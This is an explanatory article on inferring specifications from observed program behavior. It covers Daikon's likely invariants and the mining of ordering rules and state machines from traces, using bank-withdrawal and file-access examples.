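# Inferring Specifications from Observed Behavior When No Design Documentation Exists

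## What does it mean to infer a specification from behavior?

Specification inference means running or watching a software system and deriving rules from its behavior that are precise enough to check later behavior against. It is commonly needed because few programmers write such rules before they write the code, and software often stays in use after the people who understood it are gone.

*From Black Box to Blueprint*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes a business application with thousands of users that had survived only as a frozen virtual machine, a software copy of a whole computer. Hardly anyone still knew the business logic, and several attempts to modernize the system had failed. The best remaining source of knowledge was the live system, but its screens showed only the last step of logic that ran through several other core systems. Anyone testing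 such an application, or its replacement, can enter an input and read the output, but has no person or document to consult about whether the output is right.

*Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (Liu, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists causes other than age: security policies may confine source code to isolated environments, and suppliers' components and remote services may expose only an interface for other programs to call. In all these cases the system is a black box, meaning that the tester can give it inputs and observe its outputs but cannot see inside it. The tester can collect traces, each a recorded sequence of events or values from one run. *Mining Specifications*, by Ammons, Bodík and Larus, includes a trace from a network server. The trace lists fourteen calls in order, from opening a socket (an endpoint for network connections) through reads and writes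 to closing it. Each call appears with its arguments and return value, but nothing marks it as correct or mistaken.

A specification states what a system should do, precisely enough to check behavior against. An inferred specification is a rule or model derived from what the system was seen to do, which may differ from what it should do. Papers use the word "specification" inconsistently. *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) applies it to any precise description of a program's behavior. It objects to reserving the word for prior statements of intent, because the author's state of mind is unknowable anyway, but concedes that its generated specifications describe actual behavior, which may depart from what the programmer intended. *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* (Harder, Mellen and Ernst) uses a separate term, "operational abstraction",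 for a description of observed rather than desired behavior. Such a description is identical in form to a formal specification, which makes the two easy to confuse.

### Observed, actual and intended behavior

A bank's withdrawal function should subtract the amount from the balance, but refuse and leave the balance unchanged if the amount is larger than the balance. The programmer forgot the refusal, so the function always subtracts. A tester with neither code nor documents has a log of three runs. One customer had 100, withdrew 30 and was left with 70. Another had 80, withdrew 20 and was left with 60. A third had 50 and withdrew all of it.

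Those three runs are the observed behavior. The actual behavior is everything the function can do, including runs nobody has made yet, such as taking 60 from a balance of 40 and leaving −20. The intended behavior is everything the function should do. Observed behavior is always part of actual behavior. Actual and intended behavior usually overlap a great deal, and a fault is actual behavior that is not intended.

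A tool that looks for simple patterns in the log could report these rules:

| Inferred rule | True of what the function does? | True of what it should do? |
|---|---|---|
| The new balance is the old balance minus the amount | Yes | No: after a refusal the balance should not change |
| The new balance is never below zero | No: 40 minus 60 leaves −20 | Yes |
| The amount is a multiple of ten | No: the function accepts 25 | No |

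The multiple-of-ten rule is a bad generalization from a short log, and a single withdrawal of 25 would disprove it. The subtraction rule describes the function perfectly, including its fault, so a million further runs would only confirm it. The rule about zero is false of the function but states what the bank wants. It appears on the list only because no customer in the log tried to overdraw. If the log included one overdraft, the tool would correctly drop the rule. The list would then describe the function's actual behavior more accurately, but it would lose its only correct statement of what the bank wants for overdrafts.

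More observation partly closes the gap between observed and actual behavior. Harder and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the absolute value of a number. After a single test with the input 5, the inferred description is that the input always equals 5 and that the function returns it unchanged. Testing 1 loosens the description to inputs of at least 1. A separate rule for negative numbers begins to form only after a test with −1, and after −6 and 0 the description matches the textbook definition. The description is correct because the function is correct. If the function had contained a fault, the same procedure would have made that fault part of the description.

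Observation alone cannot establish whether a program's actual behavior is what was intended. Some bank accounts permit overdrafts, and for those the same function, with the same log, has no fault. Ammons and colleagues make this point formally. If the recordings are unlabeled and may contain errors, any collection of them is compatible with any set of correct behaviors, so a learner has no basis for choosing one set over another. The learner needs something from outside the data, and Ammons and colleagues supply an assumption, stated on the project's page, *Specification Mining*, as "Common behavior is correct behavior." They treat this assumption as probabilistic and have an expert examine and refine the result.

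Liu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the existing implementation is a reliable reference. They also work with three sets, but theirs are the behaviors that the tests exercise, those the code exhibits and those the candidate specification admits, so intended behavior has no separate set. Trusting the implementation is a reasonable working position for mature industrial software that has run for years. Their checks can show that a specification is consistent with the recorded runs and, within the limits of the analysis, with the code, but not that the code is right. They also do not treat a specification that passes as complete.

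Elaine Weyuker defined test adequacy in terms of inference, and Barr, Harman and colleagues restate her definition in their survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A set of input-output pairs is adequate for testing a program if the program one would infer from those pairs is equivalent both to the actual program and to its specification. The withdrawal log meets neither condition. But a tester can establish the second equivalence only with a specification, which is missing here. Barr and colleagues add that checking equivalence is undecidable in general, so the approach works only for restricted classes of program, such as those that a finite state machine can model.

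### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score inferred rules with two measures from information retrieval: precision, the share of inferred rules that are true, and recall, the share of true rules that the method inferred. In an example from Nimmer and Ernst, a tool reports six rules, of which a checker can verify four. A person had to add a fifth rule to complete the set that the checker needs. Precision is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and recall is 4/5, or 0.80.

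Precision and recall both depend on what counts as a true rule. In the withdrawal example, precision is one in three whether the standard is what the function does or what it should do, but a different rule counts as true in each case. Nimmer and Ernst measured against the code, so the faulty subtraction rule counts as a success by their standard. Over eleven small Java programs, their rules reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.91. A true rule was one that an automatic checker could verify against the program, and a missing rule was one that the checker needed to rule out run-time errors. These are strong results for a method that uses only test runs, but they are not evidence about intent, which, as Nimmer and Ernst write, no checker can assess.

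### Choosing an input and judging an output

A test supplies an input and judges the output. The part that judges the output is the test oracle, which Barr and colleagues define as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into input, program, output and oracle, and calls the oracle the difficult part.

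Research on testing has focused mostly on generating inputs. Barr and colleagues count nearly four decades of work on doing this automatically, and note that none of the advances settles how to check the results. The same imbalance holds for web services. According to the abstract of *AGORA* (Alonso, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés, 2023), test generators for these services now produce inputs in sophisticated ways, but their oracles detect little beyond crashes, regressions, and violations of the interface's written description or of good design practice. The AGORA tool treats the service as a black box and infers rules about its responses to serve as additional oracles.

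A test's inputs and its oracle can fail separately. A test that withdraws 50 from a balance of 100 will never trigger the bank's fault, however good its oracle. Withdrawing 60 from a balance of 40 does trigger the fault, but the test still passes if its oracle is the inferred subtraction rule. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a function that should return a sorted list without altering the original. A test can run every line of the code and confirm the order without checking whether the original list changed. If the test's author copied the expected result from an implementation that alters the list, the test will treat that violation as correct behavior.

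A specification written in advance can help with both jobs. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) calls a specification "executable as a test oracle" if a computer can use it to decide whether a given behavior is allowed. A tester with such a specification can generate inputs systematically or at random without writing an expected result for each by hand. An inferred specification has the same form, and a machine can run it in the same way. The central question about this family of methods is whether an inferred specification helps with either job.

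Mughal and Bilal raise a standard objection to judging outputs with an oracle drawn from the implementation: it treats current behavior as correct. Such an oracle detects changes in later versions but misses any bug that was there from the start. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism of tools that record current outputs as expected ones. Detecting later changes is still useful. If the bank's next release subtracts every withdrawal twice, the subtraction rule will expose it. But if the next release fixes the bug by adding the missing refusal, the rule will report that as a violation too. This is a false alarm, a reported violation that is not a fault.

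The tester lacks an outside reference, meaning a basis for judging correctness that does not derive from the observed runs, such as a written standard, another implementation or a person's judgment. The testing consultancy DevelopSense quotes a 1981 definition by William Howden, who described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output and listed tables, hand-calculated values and informal design descriptions as examples. Rewriting an inferred rule as documentation does not make it external. Liang and colleagues point out that a description generated from buggy code still derives from the implementation, even if the next tool in the chain reads only the description.

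It is less clear whether an inferred specification helps testers choose inputs. Nimmer and Ernst thought that using one as a template for new test cases "might add little value", since it already reflects the program's behavior over the tests that produced it. That seems right for tests that merely conform to the inferred rules, but the rules are more useful to a tester who tries to break them. A tester who reads that amounts are always multiples of ten and balances never fall below zero can try an amount that isn't a multiple of ten, then an overdraft.

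### Forms of rule and sources of evidence

Recovered specifications come in several forms. Value rules, or invariants, are properties that hold every time execution reaches a given point, like the subtraction rule. A "likely invariant" held in every observed run but might not hold in others, and the best-known tool for finding these is Daikon. Ordering rules constrain the sequence of events. For instance, a program may read from a network socket only after it has accepted a connection. A state machine combines the permitted sequences into one diagram of states and the events that lead from one to the next. A contract specifies what must hold before a call to a single operation and what will hold after it.

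Liu and colleagues show a contract for a bank deposit that a language model wrote without seeing the implementation. The model used test code and values recorded before and after each call. The contract states that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited and raises an internal checksum by 31 times that amount. The original tests checked only the balance, so if a programmer later deletes the line that updates the checksum, those tests still pass, but the contract detects the change.

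The evidence for any of these forms comes either from recording runs that happen anyway or from choosing new ones. Recording takes little effort and reflects real use, but it captures only what users happened to do, and nobody in the bank's log overdrew an account. A tester can instead query the system deliberately, as in active automata learning, where an algorithm chooses each input sequence to build a state machine. This requires a copy of the system that is safe to experiment on. With such a copy, the tester can withdraw 60 from an account holding 40 and see a balance of −20, but must still find out whether the account was meant to have an overdraft.

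## How does Daikon turn program runs into likely invariants?

Daikon finds likely invariants by elimination. It starts from a fixed list of rule patterns, called templates, fills them in with a program's variables, and deletes every resulting rule that some recorded run contradicts. It then reports the remaining rules that look unlikely to be coincidences. The tool dates from 1998. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues described it in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (1999) and published a longer journal version under the same title in 2001.

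### From a run to a list of surviving rules

Daikon first instruments the program by adding instructions that record the values of variables during execution, normally at the entry and exit of each procedure (a named block of code that other code can call). A tester then runs the instrumented program on a test suite. Each call to a procedure produces one sample at entry, containing the arguments and any other variables in scope, and another at exit, containing their values again and the return value. Rules that hold in every entry sample become preconditions, and rules that hold in every exit sample become postconditions. Because Daikon pairs each exit with its entry, a postcondition can compare a variable's new value with its old one.

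Daikon also computes quantities that the program may never store, such as the length of a list, its sum, or the element at position i. These "derived variables" let a small set of templates express compound rules. For instance, the rule that i is less than the length of a list needs only the template for comparing two numbers.

Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, count 75 templates and 25 derived variables. The main kinds of template are these:

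| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant, or a small set of values | The fee is always 2 |
| Range | The amount is at least 1 |
| Non-zero | The amount is never 0 |
| Remainder | The amount is a multiple of 10 |
| Ordering | The amount is at most the old balance |
| Linear relation between two or three variables | The new balance is the old balance minus the amount |
| Standard function | The result is the larger of two inputs |
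| Sequence property | The list is sorted, or every element is at least 0 |
| Membership | The account number occurs in the list of open accounts |
| Implication | If the procedure returns "false", the balance has not changed |

Daikon applies each one-variable template to every variable, each two-variable template to every pair, and each three-variable template to every triple. For functions such as division, where the order of the variables matters, it tries all six orders. The simplest version of the algorithm starts by assuming that every candidate invariant is true. It then reads the samples one by one and permanently drops any candidate that a sample contradicts. One contradiction is enough because the recorded values contain no measurement noise.

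Some templates contain unknown constants, which Daikon computes from the data. The relation z = ax + by + c has three, so three independent samples determine them, and each later sample needs only a quick arithmetic check. For the remainder template, Daikon computes the greatest common divisor of the differences between the observed values.

### Five withdrawals from one account

Suppose a tester instruments the faulty withdrawal function, which always subtracts, and makes four withdrawals in a row:

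| Run | Old balance | Amount | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 48 |

After three runs, Daikon has used the linear template to infer that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount, and run 4 is consistent with this. The amounts 20, 5 and 15 are also all multiples of 5, but run 4 rules out that invariant. The other remaining candidates include "the amount is at most 20" and "the amount is less than the new balance".

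The tester then adds a fifth run that withdraws 40 from the remaining 48, which leaves 8. The limit of 20 no longer holds, because the largest observed amount is now 40. The rule that the amount is less than the new balance also fails, because 40 is more than 8, but the subtraction rule still holds.

Daikon prints a surviving rule only if its score is also high enough. The Daikon user manual (2025) gives the score for a rule of the form "a is less than b" as 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n samples, and the default threshold as 0.99. After four runs, "the amount is less than the new balance" scores only 0.94, so Daikon would not print it. If the tester made three more small withdrawals instead of the large one, the score would rise to 0.992 and Daikon would print the rule, even though it would still be false of the function.

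### The chance test

The score comes from a test that asks how easily a pattern could arise by luck. Ernst and colleagues explain it with the non-zero template. Suppose that the observed values of a variable lie in a range of r whole numbers that includes zero, but that zero itself never appears. If every value in the range were equally likely, one observation would miss zero with probability 1 − 1/r, and v independent observations would all miss it with probability

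(1 − 1/r)ᵛ

Daikon reports the rule only if this probability is below a chosen threshold. With a range of 20 values and a threshold of 0.01, Daikon needs 90 observations, because 89 give a probability of 0.0104 and 90 give 0.0099. With a range of 200 values, it would need 919.

Daikon checks range rules differently. It reports the largest value it observed as an upper limit if the values just below it occur about as often as a uniform distribution would predict, or if the largest value itself occurs far more often than expected, as though larger values had been clipped to it.

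Ernst and colleagues (2001) say that this probability only helps decide whether a rule is worth showing to a user. A value below 0.01 does not mean that the rule has a 99% chance of holding for all inputs. The probability also depends on assumptions that real data often break. For example, customers do not withdraw every amount equally often, and repeated observations are not always independent.

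One of the original experiments shows what happens when samples are not independent. The program added up the elements of 100 random arrays (lists of numbers), with values from −100 to 100. No array in this batch began with zero. The first elements ranged from −99 to 96, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.6 that 100 observations would contain no zero by chance. Daikon therefore did not report, at the program's entry or exit, that the first element was never zero. But it also took samples on every pass through the program's loop, 1,107 in all, and the first element does not change during the loop. Counting those repeats as new evidence lowers the probability to about 0.0035, so Daikon reported there that the first element is never zero. The developers later changed the tool to count a value only once until the program sets the variable again.

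The threshold also affects how many spurious rules Daikon reports. Ernst and colleagues (1999) used 0.01, partly to show some spurious rules, but recommended a much smaller value for real use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates would otherwise report thousands that hold only by chance. The current default of 0.99 corresponds to the same 1% level, so a user who wants a short list of rules has reason to raise the setting above 0.99.

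### Redundant rules and the cost of more variables

Many of the surviving rules are implied by others. If a variable is always 5, it is also odd and at least 5. If two variables are always equal, every rule about one holds for the other. Daikon omits these redundant rules from its output and, where possible, avoids checking them by postponing a weaker rule for as long as the stronger rules that imply it hold. Ernst and colleagues (2007) report that these and related optimizations cut the number of rules to check by 99%.

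The number of variables at a program point has the largest effect on running time. In the text-processing program `replace`, Daikon examined an average of 71 variables per point, 6 from the program and 65 derived. Seventy-one variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples, and doubling the number of variables multiplies the triples by about eight.

In practice the cost grows more slowly, because most candidates fail within a few samples. The Daikon manual gives the running time as roughly proportional to

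(variables³ × time to falsify one candidate + true invariants × size of test suite) × number of procedures

The cubic term applies only to the short time before Daikon discards the false candidates, since only the true ones need checking against the whole test suite. In the 2001 measurements, doubling the number of variables multiplied the time by about 2.5, and using five times as many multiplied it by about eight. The article describes this growth as approximately quadratic, but those two figures fit a power of about 1.3 better. The early prototype was still slow, taking 220 seconds for an average program point with 1,000 tests.

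Users can reduce Daikon's work by tracing fewer procedures or switching off derived variables. A companion tool, DynComp, identifies which variables a program treats as the same kind of quantity, so Daikon doesn't compare a temperature with a time. According to the manual, Daikon typically runs more than ten times slower without DynComp. By narrowing the analysis in ways like these, researchers have applied Daikon to a NASA air-traffic control system of over a million lines.

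### Textbook programs and the influence of the tests

Ernst and colleagues tested whether Daikon recovers the rules that programmers intended by running it on programs with written specifications. They took the programs from *The Science of Programming*, a textbook by David Gries that derives small programs from formal specifications. Daikon reported every formally stated precondition, postcondition and loop invariant in chapters 14 and 15.

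This evidence is encouraging but limited. The programs were tiny, the researchers wrote the test suites themselves, and they did not present the experiment as conclusive. According to the 1999 paper, they also added some templates because these had helped in analyzing the Gries programs, so the list already suited the task to some degree. And because the programs were correct, their actual behavior matched their intended behavior, so the experiment could not show what Daikon would infer from a faulty one.

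The array-summing program comes from this set and shows how much Daikon's output depends on the tests. The random arrays had between 7 and 13 elements, so Daikon reported that the length is always between 7 and 13. When the researchers ran the same program on arrays with lengths and values drawn from a different distribution, Daikon instead reported that the length is at least 0, and its output matched Gries's specification almost exactly.

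Daikon also reported that the variable n equals the length of the array, which Gries had not written down. Ernst and colleagues count this as an omission in the book, and the program needs the rule if it is meant to sum a whole array. But they point out that the same code could sum just the first n elements of a longer array. Daikon reported the rule because the tests, following the author's intention, never used the code that way.

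In a similar case, Ernst and colleagues (2007) ran Daikon on a Java stack class with a fixed capacity. A stack is a store in which the last item added is the first to come out. Daikon correctly reported that the variable marking the top of the stack runs from −1, for an empty stack, to the last position in the array. It also reported that no item on the stack is ever "null", Java's marker for a missing object. The class accepts null items, but the tests never pushed one. The chance test doesn't catch this error because it only screens out coincidences, and this pattern came from the tester's choice of inputs. More tests of the same kind would only make the rule look better supported. But a person who reads the rule can see that the tests lack null items.

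Adding tests therefore helps mainly when the new tests are different. On `replace`, the researchers compared the rules from random subsets of 500 to 3,000 tests. The differences shrank most sharply between 500 and 1,000 tests, and only 2.5% of the two-variable rules differed between the suites of 2,000 and 2,500. The suite of 3,000 produced more differences than this trend suggests, which the researchers could not explain. Many of the differences were harmless shifts in a limit. For example, the reported range of one index into a 100-element array was 0 to 92 after 1,000 tests and 0 to 99 after 3,000. Extra tests can also add rules, either because a true rule now has enough support or because a procedure runs for the first time.

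Random inputs did poorly because few of them were valid search patterns, so much of `replace` hardly ran. Inputs generated from a grammar, a set of rules for what valid input looks like, gave results much closer to those from the hand-written tests. But the researchers built their grammars by reading source code and comments, so a tester with neither would have to work out the input format first.

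### Changing an undocumented program

Ernst and colleagues used the Gries programs to test Daikon's accuracy. To test its usefulness, they gave its output to two programmers who had to modify `replace`, a 563-line C program with no comments or other documentation. The program searches text for a pattern and substitutes a replacement. Its pattern language had a star operator, meaning "zero or more repetitions", and the programmers had to add a plus operator, meaning "one or more". Daikon inferred the invariants from runs of 100 of the 5,542 tests supplied with the program.

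The programmers planned to copy and adapt the procedure that handles the star. From reading it, they believed that its main loop ran on every call, which would require one position marker to always be less than another. Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal to the other. The programmers searched the recorded samples for calls in which the two were equal and found some where a marker had reached 101 or more, although the array it pointed into had only 100 elements. The program was writing past the end of the array when patterns were too long, and apparently no one had noticed the error despite the thousands of tests.

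Daikon's output accurately described what the program did, but Daikon had no rule that identified this as a fault. Two people found the fault because the output contradicted a definite expectation of their own.

Other rules saved the programmers effort or exposed gaps in the tests. Two arguments of a long procedure always had the same value, so the programmers could ignore its more general behavior. Two other procedures had always run the same number of times, which showed that the 100 tests never took one branch of the code. After the change, most of the old invariants still held, and the new procedure differed from the one for the star in the way the programmers expected.

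Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that careful reading, other analysis tools and a debugger could have uncovered all of this. The study followed one team on one task, with no comparison group, so it shows how invariants can help but doesn't measure how much time they save.

In another experiment, the researchers ran Daikon on 424 student solutions to a programming assignment about dividing pizza among a group. They picked eight relevant rules from the output for programs with perfect grades, then counted how many of them each program satisfied. Programs with higher grades tended to satisfy more rules, though none satisfied more than six. The comparison relied on graders to decide which programs were right and on the researchers to decide which rules mattered. Grades and rule counts also did not match perfectly, mainly because some programs calculated important values inside a print statement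 without storing them in variables that Daikon could record.

### What the templates leave out

Daikon can report only what its templates can express. The 2001 version did not check for linear relations among four variables or for the balancing rules of specialized tree structures, and it could not follow chains of linked objects to arbitrary length. Ernst and colleagues left some of these out to limit computation and complexity. Users can add their own templates, but they must first suspect that a certain kind of rule matters. The standard instrumenters also skip local variables, so the output describes a procedure as its callers see it.

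Conditional rules were the most important gap, and later versions partly fill it. A correct withdrawal function, for example, refuses overdrafts. The first refusal eliminates the rule that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount, and the first successful withdrawal eliminates the rule that the balance stays the same. This leaves a weak rule, such as "the new balance is at most the old one". To recover the real rule, Daikon has to split the samples into two groups and look for invariants in each. By default it can split them by which return statement ended the procedure or by whether the result was true or false. If the code does not signal a refusal in either way, the user has to supply the condition "the amount exceeds the balance" or use one of the accompanying tools that propose conditions from the source code or from clusters in the data. The faulty function needs no such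 split, so Daikon infers a neater specification for it than for the correct one.

Daikon is still used and maintained. Its code repository (2025) dates version 5.8.23 to June 4, 2025. The tool now accepts programs in C, C++, C#, Java and several other languages. It also accepts spreadsheet files, so it can work on recorded inputs and outputs even when nobody can instrument the program. *Test oracle generation for REST APIs* (2025), by Alonso, Ernst and colleagues, is the newest entry on Daikon's list of publications and deals with web services, as the earlier AGORA tool did. A converter called Beet connects Daikon to OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services.

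These rules all concern values at a particular point in a program, so none of the templates can express that a program must open a connection before reading from it, or that it must eventually close the connection.

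## How are ordering rules and state machines mined from recorded runs?

Many program interfaces work only if calls arrive in the right order. Specification mining recovers these ordering rules by looking for sequences that recur in recorded runs. Ammons and colleagues introduced the term in 2002 for a method that condenses traces into a small state machine, which an expert then corrects. Other miners start from a fixed list of patterns and look for events that fit them, much as Daikon does for values.

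### Cutting a trace into scenarios

A complete trace mixes many unrelated activities. Ammons and colleagues give the example of a program that reserves memory for every item in a list and later releases it all. Its trace contains some number of reservations followed by the same number of releases. No finite state machine can describe this for lists of every length, because it would have to keep an unlimited count. But the history of each block is one reservation followed by one release. Their tool therefore cuts traces into "scenarios", short sequences of calls that concern the same few objects.

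To help the tool find related calls, an expert lists, once per interface, which arguments change an object's state and which depend on it. The user also picks a "seed", a type of call to build scenarios around. In the fourteen-call trace of a network server, the seed could be the call that accepts a connection. It occurs twice, so the tool builds two scenarios, following shared values back to the call that opened the socket and forward to the reads, the writes and the close. The tool replaces the two connection numbers, 8 and 10, with the same symbolic name. It also puts calls that don't depend on each other into a standard order, so that the learner receives similar scenarios in a similar form.

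Shared values can also link unrelated calls. *Strauss* (Ammons, 2003), a doctoral thesis on the tool, describes a search for the source of a timestamp in X11, the system many Unix programs use to display windows. The search returned 44 arguments. Many came from calls that draw lines or copy parts of the screen, and they matched because they also happened to contain the value 0. Ignoring the zeros left seven arguments.

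### Merging states by hand

The learner now has to find a machine that accepts the scenarios and others like them. Strauss uses a variant of k-tails, an algorithm from 1972. Suppose that a tester has recorded three uses of a file:

1. open, close
2. open, read, close
3. open, read, read, close

The first step is to build a prefix tree, in which traces share a path until their events differ. This tree has seven states. The table shows which events can follow each state, one event ahead (k = 1) and up to two ahead (k = 2).

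| State | Events so far | Next event (k = 1) | Next one or two events (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | open | open; open close; open read |
| 1 | open | close; read | close; read; read close; read read |
| 2 | open close | none | none |
| 3 | open read | close; read | close; read; read close |
| 4 | open read close | none | none |
| 5 | open read read | close | close |
| 6 | open read read close | none | none |

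The second step merges states with the same entry. With k = 1, states 2, 4 and 6 become a single end state, and states 1 and 3 also merge. The tree's "read" step from state 1 to state 3 therefore becomes a loop, and the machine accepts an open, any number of reads and a close. It would accept 300 reads, although no recorded run has more than two. State 5 stays separate, but the loop already covers every sequence that passes through it.

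With k = 2, states 1 and 3 stay separate because two more reads can follow state 1 but not state 3. Only the end states merge, and the machine accepts exactly the three recorded traces. With k = 0, all seven states merge into one, which allows the events in any order, even a close before an open. Ammons defines tails slightly differently, counting only continuations that complete a trace. Under that definition, the loop also appears with k = 2 and disappears with k = 3.

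For files, the loop is right. But suppose the same three traces came from a cash machine, where "open" means inserting a card, "read" means entering a wrong PIN and "close" means getting the card back. If the machine keeps the card after a third wrong PIN, the loop is a serious error and the more cautious result is correct. The traces are the same in both cases, so they can't show which value of k to use.

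Strauss's variant also compares how often each continuation occurs. It tries values of k from 1 to 6 with several merging criteria and keeps the machine with the shortest "message length", which is the number of bits needed to describe the machine plus the number needed to describe the traces with its help. This penalizes both machines that merely list the traces, because they take many bits to describe, and machines that allow everything, because they do little to shorten the description of the traces. The measure is a principled compromise, but it still favors simple machines and cannot detect a limit on PIN attempts.

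State merging remains one of the main ways to learn state machines from recorded runs. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, added a general version of it to AALpy, an open-source library that researchers have applied to communication protocols and neural networks. Their traces pair every input with an output, so if the system is deterministic, the library can reject any merge that would give the same input two different outputs in one state. This check isn't possible with a plain list of calls. Even with outputs, some learners merge too many states when data are scarce, which von Berg and Aichernig describe as a known problem.

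### What the method found in X11

After merging, Strauss's original design removes the transitions that a run through the machine is least likely to use. Removing transitions with low counts could discard essential ones. If every run enters a loop once and then goes around it thousands of times, the transition into the loop has a low count compared with those inside it, even though every run uses it. An expert then inspects the remaining machine.

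Ammons and colleagues tested this on a documented rule for copying and pasting in X11. A program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. The miner failed to find this rule when they trained it on all their programs together, because several traces broke the rule. They then added programs one at a time, checking each new trace against the specification mined so far. An expert examined every mismatch and decided whether to widen the specification or reject the trace.

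Of the 16 programs processed, the first supplied the initial specification and four passed without inspection. Six failed only because the specification was still too narrow. The remaining five broke the rule. Two had bugs, and three were harmless because they used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol. The final machine had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the manual. This is good evidence that the method can formalize a known rule, but weaker evidence that it can discover an unknown one, because an expert who knew the rule decided which traces to keep.

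The thesis went further, with 90 traces from 72 programs. Ammons obtained 17 specifications and used them to find 61 distinct bugs:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Performance errors, such as needless waiting | 32 |
| Violations of a protocol between programs | 19 |
| Resource leaks | 8 |
| Errors in any program that uses the interface | 2 |

The thesis also reports a total of 199 errors, which matches counting one error for each rule a program broke, excluding overlapping rules. Seven of the specifications began with an existing informal rule, usually from a programming manual. For the other ten, an automatic analysis suggested which calls belonged together by looking for arguments that shared unusual values. It made 25 suggestions, so 15 did not lead to a specification.

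The mined specifications also needed correcting. A companion tool called Cable groups similar scenarios so that an expert can accept or reject a whole group. This took less than a third as many decisions as reviewing each scenario individually, and in one case it took 28 instead of 224.

### Mining with fixed patterns

Learning a whole machine is slow, and the user has to choose the relevant calls first. A miner can avoid both problems by fixing the form of the rule in advance. Yang, Evans and colleagues, in *Perracotta* (2006), concentrated on strict alternation, in which events P and S take turns, starting with P. Their tool tries every ordered pair of event types. The trace "lock, unlock, lock, unlock" fits the rule that lock alternates with unlock, but breaks the reverse rule at the first event. The running time is proportional to the trace length times the number of event types, so the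 method can handle very large programs.

Real traces rarely fit a rule perfectly. Programmers forget to release locks, particularly on paths that seldom run, and some recordings start late or omit which lock a call refers to. If a program takes locks A and B and then releases both, a trace without the names shows two lock calls in a row, which looks like a violation. An earlier version of the tool dropped a rule after a single violation, as Daikon does.

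Yang and colleagues instead score each rule by how often it holds. They divide the trace into groups, each consisting of one or more Ps followed by one or more Ss, and calculate

satisfaction rate = groups with exactly one P and one S ÷ all groups

Suppose a program takes a lock 20 times and once, partway through, fails to release it. This produces 18 correct pairs and one group with two locks and one unlock, so the rate is 18/19, or 0.947. The rule passes a threshold of 0.90 but not one of 0.95. The score also doesn't reflect how badly a group fails, so five missed releases in a row count as one failed group, just as a single missed release does.

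On the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, this approach produced 56 rules that the researchers considered interesting. Microsoft's checker for device drivers already enforced many of them, which is independent support for those rules. When the researchers gave the mined rules to a program that analyzes source code, it led them to a significant, previously unknown bug. The University of Virginia's project page mentions many previously undetected bugs.

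Rules about pairs of events are very small, but Gabel and Su showed in *Javert* (2008) how to combine them into larger ones. Their tool looks for alternating pairs and triples in which a middle event may repeat, such as open, any number of reads, close. If it also finds open, any number of seeks, close, it infers that reads and seeks may mix freely between opening and closing. If "connect" alternates with both "open" and "close", it puts "connect" at the front. Each step is logically sound, so the combined rule holds whenever the small ones do. Processing the largest set of traces, with 26.6 million events, took about 36 minutes.

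These steps are sound only in the sense that every rule they produce describes the traces. Gabel and Su counted a rule as real if data flowed between its calls in the source code. Across seven projects, 70 of the 157 rules with at least four events (45%) met this test, and the share was almost the same (46%) for rules with at least ten. Gabel and Su suggest that larger rules are more reliable, which was true in some of the projects but not over all seven together.

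Pattern miners can find relationships between calls that nobody thought to examine together, but only if those relationships fit a pattern someone has listed. For example, Javert's patterns cannot describe a final call that may repeat. Strauss can learn patterns that nobody anticipated, but only among the calls that the user or its own analysis selected.

### Why every miner needs a bias

The file and the cash machine illustrate a general limit that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. In his setting, a learner receives permitted sequences one at a time and revises its guess about the whole set after each. It eventually sees every permitted sequence and never sees a forbidden one. The learner succeeds if it reaches a correct guess and never changes it. Gold proved that no single learner can succeed for every "language", or set of permitted sequences, that a finite state machine can describe.

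The proof works by forcing the learner to keep changing its mind. Suppose that a system allows either unlimited reads or reads up to some fixed limit:

1. Show the learner only "open, close", over and over. If the limit is zero, it will never see anything else, so a successful learner must at some point guess a limit of zero.
2. Then add "open, read, close" and repeat both traces until the learner guesses a limit of one.
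3. Add the trace with two reads, then the one with three, and continue in the same way forever.

The learner has then seen every sequence that an unlimited system allows, but it has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on "no limit". A learner could avoid this by guessing "no limit" early, but it would then be wrong about any system that has a limit. No further permitted example could correct it, because all of them would fit its guess. Ammons and colleagues point out that any finite list of examples from an infinite language could also have come from a finite one.

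If the tester learns that the cash machine never returns a card after three wrong PINs, that one forbidden example rules out the loop. A learner given every example, each labeled as permitted or forbidden, can eventually identify any language of this kind. Recorded runs are unlabeled and finite, and they may include mistakes, so a miner has less information than Gold's learner.

Mining can still work despite the theorem, which applies to learners that must handle every possible finite state machine. A learner that rules out some machines in advance, or prefers some to others, can do better. Such a restriction or preference is called a bias, and every miner has one. In k-tails it is the choice of k, to which Strauss adds a preference for short descriptions. In Perracotta and Javert it is the list of patterns. Cognitive scientists have faced a similar problem in explaining how children learn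 language, since children may hear few examples of incorrect sentences. Some conclude that children must have an innate ability that fills the gap, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what Gold's theorem shows.

The frequency of patterns in the traces can supply part of the missing evidence. If 10,000 traces include many files that are read twice and none that are read three times, a limit of two reads becomes plausible. Ammons and colleagues therefore treat the traces as random output from a machine that gives correct sequences high probability. But earlier research had shown that no efficient algorithm can closely approximate every such machine, and the efficient method they cite works only for machines without loops. Since many real rules need loops, they chose a fast learner with no guarantee of accuracy.

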